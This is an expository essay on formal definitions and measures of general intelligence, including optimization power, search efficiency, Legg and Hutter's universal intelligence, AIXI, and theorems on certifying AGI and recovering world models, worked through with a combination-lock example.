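Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described optimization power in a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. To compute it, one ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent attained, and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one attained}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

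Each bit halves the share. Twenty bits means that about one outcome in a million would have been as good.

If the possible outcomes are the states an agent could reach in a deterministic world, the highest possible optimization power is the logarithm of the number of those states, which is the agent's empowerment. Empowerment is then the most optimization power that anyone could show in the agent's position, while the agent's own optimization power depends on the outcome it attained.

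An agent that opens the lock in six presses reaches the best of seven states, so it scores 2.8 bits. Scored over the 4,096 possible six-press sequences, only one of which opens the lock, the same result is worth 12 bits. It can also be scored over the histories the display could show. The lock either advances or starts over at each press, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible histories, and opening it scores 6 bits. The table gives the scores for other results, assuming the agent prefers higher-numbered states.

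| State after six presses | Bits over 7 states | Bits over 64 display histories | Bits over 4,096 press sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 (open) | 2.8 | 6 | 12 |

The agent and the lock are the same in every column, but the scores differ in more than their units, because getting halfway earns half the full score over histories or sequences and only 29 percent of it over states.

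Random pressing has a 1 in 4,096 chance of opening the lock in six presses, which gives a score of 12 bits, but this score depends on the keypad. Adding four buttons that always send the lock back to the start would increase the number of sequences to $8^6 = 262{,}144$ and the score to 18 bits, even though an agent that knows the code would press the same six buttons as before.

Another problem is that the score depends only on the outcome, so the random agent also gets 12 bits once it opens the lock. Yudkowsky addressed this by treating intelligence as optimization power relative to the resources used. One way to do that is to base the score on the probability that random pressing would open the lock in the same number of presses. Opening it within 6 presses then scores 12 bits, within 38 presses (about the learner's average) 7.4 bits, and within 5,460 presses (the random agent's average)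 0.7 bits. These scores at least put the agents in a sensible order.

Measuring optimization power also requires knowing what the agent prefers. If one infers its preferences from the result, everything counts as a superb optimizer, even a stone that rolls down a hill, because the spot where it stopped is taken to be the one it preferred. Even with preferences fixed in advance, simple devices can score high. A thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of its setting, when the temperature could have been anywhere in a 40-degree range, scores 5.3 bits for one reading. Over a day of hourly readings, if one counts every combination of 24 temperatures as a possible outcome, it scores 128 bits, ten times as many as opening the lock.

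### Navigating any space at all

Biologists who compare very different organisms can't rely on a shared body or habitat, so some, like AI researchers, have turned to state spaces. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues treat intelligence as skill at navigating a space of possible states, whatever the space consists of. They build on the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means.

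In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe cells as navigating the space of possible anatomies and reaching the same region of it from many starting points. For example, salamanders regrow a limb from wherever it was cut, and the misplaced parts of a tadpole's scrambled face rearrange themselves into a normal frog's face. They extend the idea to language models, which they describe as navigating a space of language. They add that any system that learns must also keep revising its map of the space.

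Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn this into a number. They describe a problem by its states, the available moves and their costs, the moves that physics forbids, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system looks. Their measure, search efficiency, compares the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk with the average cost for the agent:

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\text{cost of blind search}}{\text{cost for the agent}}.$$

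A $K$ of 0 means an agent does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it needs a tenth as much of the resource being measured. If that resource is presses, $K$ on the lock is 3.0 for the agent that knows the code, 2.2 for the learner and 0 for the random agent. ARC-AGI-3's action efficiency also counts the actions a system needs, but its baseline is people.

The first biological example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls toward a chemical signal. It takes about 100 seconds to cover ten times its own length when following the signal, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 seconds if it moved at random. This gives a $K$ of 2.2 to 2.3, roughly the score of the lock learner, a program of a few lines. Another standard formula for the random walk halves its duration, which lowers $K$ by 0.3.

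Their other example is much more striking. A solution of barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* within three days. By day 37, the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts in the new heads differ in activity from before. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm only had to find the right ten of these to change. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to pick ten, and 100,000 stem cells that each tried a new combination every 30 hours would need $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years to get through them all. Dividing by 37 days gives a $K$ of about 21. (In one place they describe the saving as "roughly ten-billion-fold", which doesn't match; a $K$ of 21 means a factor of $10^{21}$.)

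Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but almost all of it comes from assuming that the worm has to find ten genes. With five genes, the same calculation would give 8.6. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, a blind search would succeed about a million times sooner and $K$ would drop by about six. The worm plausibly does far better than chance, but the experiment doesn't come close to establishing how much better.

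A high $K$ also doesn't show that any searching took place. A machine that reads a lock's 38-press code off a strip of paper and presses the buttons would have a $K$ of about 21.4, slightly above the flatworm's. Hartl and colleagues point out that flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, which suggests that evolution can't have stored this particular solution. That is a good reply, but evolution could still have stored a general response to disturbed ion channels, which would leave the worm with much less to search.

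Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge how much $K$ depends on the baseline. For a small circuit of brain cells, the random walk could run through the strengths of the connections, the firing rates or the individual spikes, and $K$ would change with the choice. The same is true of the lock. If the blind searcher chooses between "advance" and "start over" with equal odds, instead of choosing among four buttons, it needs 126 moves on average, and the $K$ of the agent that knows the code falls from 3.0 to 1.3. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider it a strength that researchers must state such choices to calculate $K$, and it is one, because a critic can then redo the calculation. But a difference between an amoeba's $K$ and a flatworm's may reflect how the researchers described the two problems, and not only what the organisms can do.

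They also present $K$ as additive over independent parts of a problem, but this holds only if the cost ratios multiply, and often they don't. To open two separate three-press locks one after the other, a random agent needs 168 presses on average, and an agent that knows the codes needs six. Each lock has a $K$ of 1.4, and so does the pair. The ratios multiply, or nearly so, when a late mistake undoes earlier progress, as on a single lock with a six-press code.

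### Strong bodies, rich environments and single cells

As a criterion for AGI, empowerment would mostly reward having a strong body in a rich environment. An agent that can push a box has more empowerment than one that can only perceive it, and a toddler in a room full of switches may have more than a physicist in a locked cell. Salge and colleagues would probably accept this. They propose empowerment as an account of why organisms prefer being rich, healthy and free, and as a motivation for artificial agents that have no specific task. For those purposes, it's fine that imprisonment lowers an agent's score without making it less intelligent.

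$K$ handles strong bodies better, because the random searcher has the same body as the agent. A crowbar that helps the agent open a door also helps the random searcher. $K$ does not handle large environments as well. When the code grows from six presses to twenty, the $K$ of an agent that knows the code rises from 3.0 to 10.9, although the agent has become no more capable except that it stores a longer code. This conflicts with Chis-Ciure and Levin's claim that the ratio automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task.

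$K$ is designed so that single cells score above zero, and several philosophers think this stretches the word "cognition" too far. Fred Adams argues that cognition requires representing things, representing them under a particular aspect and being able to get them wrong. Carrie Figdor objects to assigning the same mental functions to distantly related organisms without regard to how each lineage evolved them. The reply is that these are matters of degree. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, argues that looking for a sharp line between true cognition and mere physics is hopeless, because evolution never crossed one in a single generation and engineers can now build hybrids of living tissue and machinery at almost any point between the two. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, goes further and treats intelligence as a property of all systems, including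 purely physical ones, scoring each relative to the difficulty of its goals.

Levin's argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who insists that an amoeba has no intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin don't claim that $K$ captures everything Adams means by cognition, and a measure can be useful without a threshold. But a criterion for AGI needs a threshold, and a continuum doesn't provide one. If we set it at a $K$ of 10, for example, the machine with the strip of paper would pass on any sufficiently long code.

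The larger difficulty is that "general" refers to breadth, while each of these scores describes one agent in one space. A flatworm could have a $K$ of 21 when its head dissolves and a $K$ of 0 at the lock, and a thermostat's 128 bits are all about temperature. Even a high score in a single space would not show how broad an agent's abilities are. An average over many spaces might, if there were some way to weight them.

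## Universal intelligence: scoring an agent over all environments

Averaging an agent's results over many environments requires a weight for each environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights that require no list of tasks and no comparison with people. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that the proposal grew out of a survey of about 70 informal definitions of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter condensed into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

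### The formula, term by term

The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

An agent $\pi$ is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, and $E$ is the set of environments.

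The environment rewards the agent for doing the right thing instead of giving it instructions, because a tester can't assume that a machine understands language, any more than an animal trainer can assume that an animal does. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback that psychologists know from work with animals. The subject has to discover what the task is as well as solve it, and its score reflects both. A goal-complete AI, by contrast, receives its goal as an input.

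Adding up rewards over time raises the question of how patient the agent should be. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps they are 900 and 936. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for each step of delay. But a factor of 0.95 makes the agent effectively plan only about 20 steps ahead, and any other factor would be just as arbitrary. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that any preference for speed is part of the environment.

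The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter want the range as wide as possible because they see adaptability as the main difference between people and the AI systems of the time. Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one and most have no structure for an agent to learn.

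The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so the score is also at most 1. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite set, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that they would make learning useless anyway. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and the weights similarly favor agents that expect simple patterns.

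A reachability test is a special case. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent attains a goal, and nothing otherwise. $V$ is then the probability that the agent ever attains it. With no deadline, all three agents from the first section score 1 on the combination lock. An environment can include a budget by giving the reward only if the lock opens within, say, 100 presses. Each choice of lock, goal and budget is then a separate environment in the sum.

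If every code takes the same number of bits to specify, all 4,096 locks have equal weight. The 49-entry table opens only the lock it was made for, because on any other lock it repeats the same wrong press forever.

| Agent | Chance of success on the table's own lock | Average over all 4,096 locks |
|---|---|---|
| 49-entry table | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Learns from the display | 1 | 1 |
| Presses at random | 0.017 | 0.017 |

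Over all the locks, even the random agent scores about 70 times as much as the table. The measure therefore shows how poorly the table does across different locks, which a test on a single lock could not show, and it does so without a domain-specific metric.

The measure's weights are less helpful for judging competence in the real world. An environment that takes 110 bits to describe gets $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times less weight than one that takes 10, and almost any situation people care about takes far more than 110 bits. A complex environment also isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

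### Why nobody can compute the score

The sum has infinitely many terms, and each $V$ covers an unlimited future. These obstacles alone would be manageable, since one could stop once the remaining terms were small enough. $K$ is a more serious obstacle, because proving that a 100-bit program is the shortest for some environment requires ruling out every shorter program, some of which may run for a very long time before producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

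No program can compute $K$. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first environment with a complexity above a million bits and then simulate that environment. But this longer program would still be far shorter than a million bits, so the environment's complexity would also have to be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can find upper limits for $K$ by running programs for longer and longer, but never know that a limit is final.

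The agent with the highest possible score is also uncomputable. Hutter defined it in 2000 and called it AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is "Pareto optimal", which means that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. But many agents can beat it in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system, by contrast, was built for roads and would do badly elsewhere. AIXI deserves its high score for breadth, but an employer deciding whether a machine could take over a job would care more about what the machine already knows.

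### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, the language is a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Veness call the reference machine. Running one machine's programs on another takes an interpreter, so changing the machine changes $K$ by at most the interpreter's length. A 1,000-bit interpreter could still change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$.

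Changing the reference machine adds a limited number of mistakes for a system that only makes predictions. Even if it starts with absurd expectations, it keeps receiving data that can correct them, whatever it predicts. An agent's actions affect which data it receives, so it may never see the data that would correct its expectations.

Leike and Hutter (2015) turned this into a series of proofs in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For an agent that does nothing, one can construct a universal machine on which the simplest environment, by a wide margin, behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. Every other environment is still in the sum but has little weight, so doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. The same construction works for any computable policy.

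AIXI also does badly if it weights its hypotheses by this machine. It stays idle unless it expects idleness to bring almost no reward, and because it never acts, it never discovers that the threat was false. Leike and Hutter show that such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when the test uses an ordinary machine. Someone who knows an ordinary AIXI's first action can also rig the test against it, by putting most of the weight on an environment that gives no reward after that action and a reward of 1 after any other.

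Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a standard one would not necessarily exclude contrived machines, because their interpreters can be short too. Leike and Hutter consider a machine rigged to keep AIXI idle whenever it expects idleness to earn more than 1 percent of the maximum reward. They calculate that this machine can run the standard machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the standard machine, the policy and the threshold, but "do nothing" is a very short policy. A limit on length would also have to refer to some standard machine, and nobody has found a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

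Tor Lattimore designed an agent that keeps trying new actions and, on average over time, approaches the best possible results whatever the machine. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since it may then be doing as well as any agent could from there. The choice of machine matters most for locks that can jam, and much less in environments where every state remains reachable from every other, like the original lock. If AIXI considers only such environments and looks further and further ahead, a bad choice of machine does no lasting harm.

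Researchers had hoped that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites bad weights as the reason it may not. A body testing for AGI could publish a simple reference machine before seeing any of the agents, so that nobody could tailor the machine to a favorite. But the scores would hold only for that machine, and choosing it would amount to choosing which tasks matter.

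### Estimating the sum from random programs

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test that a computer can run by generating random programs and using each one as an environment. A program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$ of being generated, so simple environments appear more often without anyone calculating $K$. Skipping that calculation saved a lot of computation, since an earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one that was 15 symbols long.

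The programs were in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth for random numbers. They discarded any program that computed for more than 1,000 steps between actions, because no method can tell whether such a program would ever finish. About 90 percent stayed within the limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and each program ran once with its rewards as written and once with their signs reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

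They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. The simplest agent acted at random, and the next simplest tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI needed long episodes to rank first because it learned more slowly than the simpler agents. Giving it more simulations per step consistently raised its score.

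The rankings barely changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, the order of the output or the computing limit. But these are small changes to one language, and they tried no other. They were encouraged that the first machine they picked had worked, reasonably so, since they hadn't searched for one that gave the right answer. Still, one success isn't enough to tell how often a plain machine would fail.

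People may also do poorly on such a test. Legg and Veness found many of the environments with programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. They also describe experiments by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in random environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, a narrow system could match humans on a test of universal intelligence, because the test would consist mostly of puzzles that humans have never needed to solve.

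In theory, a narrow system could even come close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter point out that if later rewards count for less, a table of AIXI's responses to every possible history of the first $k$ steps would score almost as high as AIXI for large enough $k$. Nobody will build this table, because even with only seven possible observations per step, there are about $8 \times 10^{16}$ histories of 20 steps. The example still matters because it shows that a high score doesn't tell us whether the agent worked anything out, which is also why Deutsch doubts behavioral tests.

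### Comparing sets of tasks, and counting the help

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes AIXI's problems to the interpreter between the agent and the world. If the agent's machine differs from the one that scores the agent, the agent in effect acts in one reality while another determines whether it succeeds. Bennett removes the interpreter by treating mind, body and surroundings as a single system, which a finite set of true-or-false statements can describe. A task is then either complete or not, with no rewards to add up.

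One model outranks another if it can complete every task that the other can and at least one more. This comparison doesn't weight the tasks, so when it ranks two models, nobody can object to the tester's choice of weights. For example, the learner outranks the 49-entry table at opening locks because it opens the one lock the table can open and 4,095 others.

The trouble is that most pairs of agents have no ranking. Two tables made for different locks each open one that the other can't. A calculator multiplies 50-digit numbers faster than any person, so a person can never outrank it if that is one of the tasks. With $n$ tasks there are $2^n$ possible sets, and if every set is equally likely, the probability that one of two sets contains the other is

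$$\frac{2 \cdot 3^n - 2^n}{4^n}.$$

For 10 tasks this is 11 percent, and for 100 tasks it is less than one in a trillion. Agents that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so real agents would be easier to compare than in this calculation, but a criterion for AGI has to work even when a rival is better at some tasks.

Bennett also uses a number called "weakness" to indicate how many tasks a model can complete. In his experiments, choosing models by weakness worked substantially better than choosing them by description length. Weakness is computable, unlike $K$, because the set of statements is finite. Counting tasks ranks every pair, but the count depends on what one calls a task. For example, opening the 4,096 locks could be 4,096 tasks or one. The way the world is described therefore has some of the influence that the reference machine had before.

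Another approach is to discount an agent's success by how much somebody had to modify it for each goal. Let $s_g(m)$ be the agent's best result on goal $g$, from 0 to 1, after modifications of size $m$ or less. Its generality is

$$G = \sum_g w_g \int_0^\infty s_g(m)\,\lambda(m)\,dm,$$

where $\lambda$ gives less weight to larger modifications and $w_g$ is the importance of the goal. Any machine can attain almost any goal if engineers may rebuild it from scratch, and the discount makes them pay for that. For a language model, the modification could simply be the prompt. A one-line request would cost little, while a prompt that spelled out every step would cost a lot. The measure thereby separates a system that needs only a goal from one that needs a program, which Shapira's analogy with universal computers did not.

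In the lock example, suppose that every 12 bits of modification halve the value of a success. When the code changes, the learner needs no modification and scores 1. A program that stores the code needs 12 bits to replace it and scores 0.5. The table needs 49 new entries of 2 bits each and scores about 0.0035. This order is sensible, but the gaps depend on the discount. If it takes 98 bits to halve the value, the program scores 0.92 and the table 0.5. The importance of each goal must also be chosen, so the measure still needs weights. François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rests on a similar intuition.

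### Generality relative to a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this need can't be removed at all. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget. An agent must satisfy nine axioms. The central one, breadth, requires that for tasks $\tau$ drawn from the distribution $D$,

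$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D}\big[\text{score}(\tau) \geq \theta\big] \geq 1 - \delta .$$

The agent must reach the pass mark $\theta$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks. The other axioms concern learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks, robustness, pursuing high-level goals, using tools, knowing its chance of success, and obeying constraints.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the distribution's weight on one or the other. This clearly works for breadth, since the 49-entry table passes if every task is the table's own lock and fails if the tasks cover all 4,096 locks. The proof is insufficient for other axioms. Transfer, for instance, requires that practice improve the agent's results, and doing one task well doesn't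 guarantee that.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy generality, but his proof requires moving more than a share $\delta$ of the weight. If $\delta$ is 5 percent and an agent fails nothing, moving 1 percent of the weight to a task it can't do raises its failure rate to 1 percent, which is well within the limit. A tiny change can destroy generality only if the agent was barely passing before.

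The broader conclusion that generality is undefined without a distribution goes too far for a similar reason. Majumdar shows that an agent's lowest possible average score, across all distributions over a finite family of tasks, is its score on its worst task. That score will be close to zero for many families, but the learner opens all 4,096 locks within 69 presses, so with a budget of 100 presses it passes under every distribution over them. A claim of generality therefore doesn't need a distribution if the agent succeeds at every task in the family. The claim must still specify the family, and for AGI, deciding what belongs in it is most of the problem.

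### What Rice's theorem rules out

Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no computer program can certify AGI. A certifier would take the code of any agent and answer yes or no. It would have to be sound, meaning that it approved only AGIs, and complete, meaning that it approved every AGI.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem in 1953 about properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, if a certifier could always determine whether an agent will ever open the lock, we could use it to decide whether any given program $P$ finishes. We would build an agent that first runs $P$ to the end and then enters the correct code, so that it opens the lock if and only if $P$ finishes. Turing proved that no program can decide this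 for every $P$, so no such certifier can exist.

The argument only works if an agent can compute for an unlimited time before pressing a button. Majumdar's definition gives every agent a budget that includes limits on computing and time, so a tester can run the agent until the time is up. If $P$ hasn't finished by then, the agent has failed, even if $P$ would have finished later.

For a finite family of tasks, this gives a certifier of the kind Majumdar says can't exist. Testing one agent on all 4,096 locks takes at most 409,600 presses, or just under five days at one press per second. The learner passes and the table fails. If an agent makes a limited number of random choices, one can check every possible outcome. The other eight axioms also reduce to finite calculations if the tasks and permitted disturbances are finite. An agent with a budget of 100 presses couldn't complete this test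 on itself, but only because it would run out of time.

The result also holds for infinite families of tasks. If the tasks include locks with codes of every length, each with a generous time limit, we can build an agent that first runs $P$ for as many steps as the code has presses. If $P$ has finished by then, the agent leaves the lock closed. Otherwise it acts like the learner. This agent opens locks of every length if and only if $P$ never finishes, so no certifier can always decide whether an agent of this kind succeeds at every task.

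Even here, Majumdar's tolerance for failure makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the probability of a code's length halves with each additional press, so that half the locks have one-press codes, a quarter have two-press codes and so on. Codes longer than ten presses then have a combined probability of about 0.1 percent. A tester who tries each of the 1.4 million locks with codes of up to ten presses knows the agent's success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and can narrow that margin by continuing. Whether an agent meets the threshold remains undecidable when its success rate is extremely close to it, but few people would want a declaration of AGI to depend on so small a difference.

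Rice's theorem also leaves room for certifiers that sometimes answer "don't know". One can prove that the learner opens any lock of length $n$ within $n + 3n(n+1)/2$ presses, a result that covers infinitely many tasks. A tester who needs only strong evidence can draw tasks at random. If the agent passes 299 in a row, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it would pass more than 99 percent of tasks from the same distribution. Majumdar concludes that self-improving AI can't rely on certifying its own generality, but he allows that it may improve on the tasks it observes. No theorem rules out a system that tests its successors on random samples or proves particular facts about them. The main weakness of evidence from random samples is that it covers only the distribution the tasks came from.

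### The cost of deciding what is reachable

The halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever finishes, is a reachability problem because a program finishes when its machine reaches a final state. It is undecidable only because the machine's memory has no limit. In a finite environment, one can always decide whether a goal is reachable, and a fair test depends on knowing this.

The amount of work depends on how the environment is described to the tester. If the tester has an explicit list of states and transitions, the procedure from the first section finds every reachable state in time proportional to the length of the list. The lock has seven states and 28 transitions, so this takes seconds by hand.

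Larger environments are rarely described by listing every state. A control panel with 100 switches has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, but a page or two may be enough to describe what each action needs and changes. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, for problems described this way, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the description, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and at least as hard as any other in it. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest cases take exponential time, though nobody has proved it.

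One source of difficulty is the length of the plans, since a task that can be described in a paragraph can require a very long one. Suppose a panel has 40 switches, all off. An agent can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. The panel then counts upward in binary, so turning on all 40 switches takes $2^{40} - 1$ actions, or about 35,000 years at one action per second.

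A program can check such a panel without storing every state along the way. To find out whether a plan of up to $2^{100}$ steps exists, it can try each possible state as a halfway point, then split each half in the same way. At any moment it has to store only about 100 halfway points of 100 bits each. It saves memory by redoing the same work, which can take even longer than exploring the states directly.

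These are worst cases, and many large environments have a structure that makes the question easy. Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ reachable arrangements, but a few simple checks show whether a given arrangement is one of them. If somebody takes the cube apart and reassembles it at random, it has a one in twelve chance of being solvable. Puzzle setters avoid the problem by starting with a solved cube and scrambling it with legal moves.

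In other environments, a tester can similarly let a program act at random and use a state it visited as the goal. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, but it rarely selects states that are hard to reach by chance. On the lock, random runs of 100 presses rarely reach the open state, so a test built from them would usually leave out the goal that most clearly distinguishes the learner from blind search.

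## What follows if an agent can attain any goal in one environment

Suppose a tester overcomes these difficulties and finds an agent that attains every reachable goal in some environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must have a model of how the environment works. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first move toward each one can work out approximately where every action leads from every state.

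### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also requires that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent sees the current state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The lock meets these conditions, but the version that jams at the tenth wrong press does not, because no action leads out of the jammed state.

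The simplest goals are to reach a set of states or state-action pairs now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these subgoals, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Some goals allow only one attempt. An agent with the goal "Get the lock to state 2, press C, and have it advance at once" fails permanently if C is the wrong button.

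The agent must attain each goal of depth $n$ or less with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability any agent could achieve, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Because the test compares the agent with the best possible one, failing at an impossible goal doesn't lower its score, and scoring requires no domain-specific metric. The test also doesn't limit the number of actions, so a goal that must "eventually" be attained can be attained after a billion presses.

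Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, a tester can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### Reading probabilities off either-or choices

Suppose the lock is worn, so that the correct button works only 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the lock where it is. The correct button in state 0 is B. To learn the 30 percent figure from an agent, a tester can offer it a goal with two alternatives:

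- press C first, then press B in state 0 ten times in all, with the lock advancing at most $k$ times;
- press D first, then do the same, with the lock advancing more than $k$ times.

The first press commits the agent to one alternative. The second alternative is much more likely to succeed when $k$ is 0, and the first when $k$ is 9. The best agent switches from D to C at $k = 3$, where the first alternative's chance of success rises from 38 to 65 percent. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives the right answer, 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, because near the middle even the worse alternative is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The tester's estimate then lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

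More tries make the estimate more accurate. Each try adds two subgoals, one for pressing B in state 0 and one for the result, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The table gives the theorem's bound for the worn button.

| Goal depth | Tries | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | no information |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
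| 200,001 | 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.014 |

Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 2,001 and a failure rate of 0.5 is 0.0014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the outcome as impossible.

On the unworn lock, every probability is 0 or 1, and the tester recovers each one exactly from a single try if the failure rate is below 1. The tester can find the code by asking about three buttons at each of the six positions. The tester needs only the agent's first press in reply to each of these 18 questions and never has to operate the lock.

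The learner from the first section would do badly here. It can eventually bring a new lock to any of the seven states, but it has no basis for choosing a first press before it has tried the buttons. "Any goal" in the theorem therefore means more than "any state". The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior doesn't require a model because the world is its own best model. The learner is a small example of this, since it checks the display instead of a stored code. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, but their proof relies on goals that force an agent to commit to a choice before it can test its options. Such goals do occur in nature, since, as they point out, an animal can't try repeatedly when a failure might kill it.

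"Contain" is also a weak term here, meaning only that the agent's choices determine a model. Richens and colleagues state that the agent might not use that model to plan. The 49-entry table contains a model in this sense, because its entry for getting from state 2 to state 3 is the third press of the code.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from what they observed, and used it to choose their actions. The recovery program had access only to those choices.

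For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, then hardly changed up to depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error probably reflects the limits of what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent observes each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves an average error of about 0.03.

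The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect an agent from outside. But these agents were built with models, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would find in an agent trained without one.

### Agents that plan one step ahead

The bound is useless at depth 1, where it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that any other method would also fail there, because an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal, such as "have the lock in state 1 after the next press", without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work. On the worn lock, B is the best way out of state 0 whether it works 30 percent of the time or 90 percent.

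The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities. The result is weaker for an ordinary lock. If a tester already knows that exactly one button works in each state, they can work out the whole code from the choices of a one-step agent that always picks the right button.

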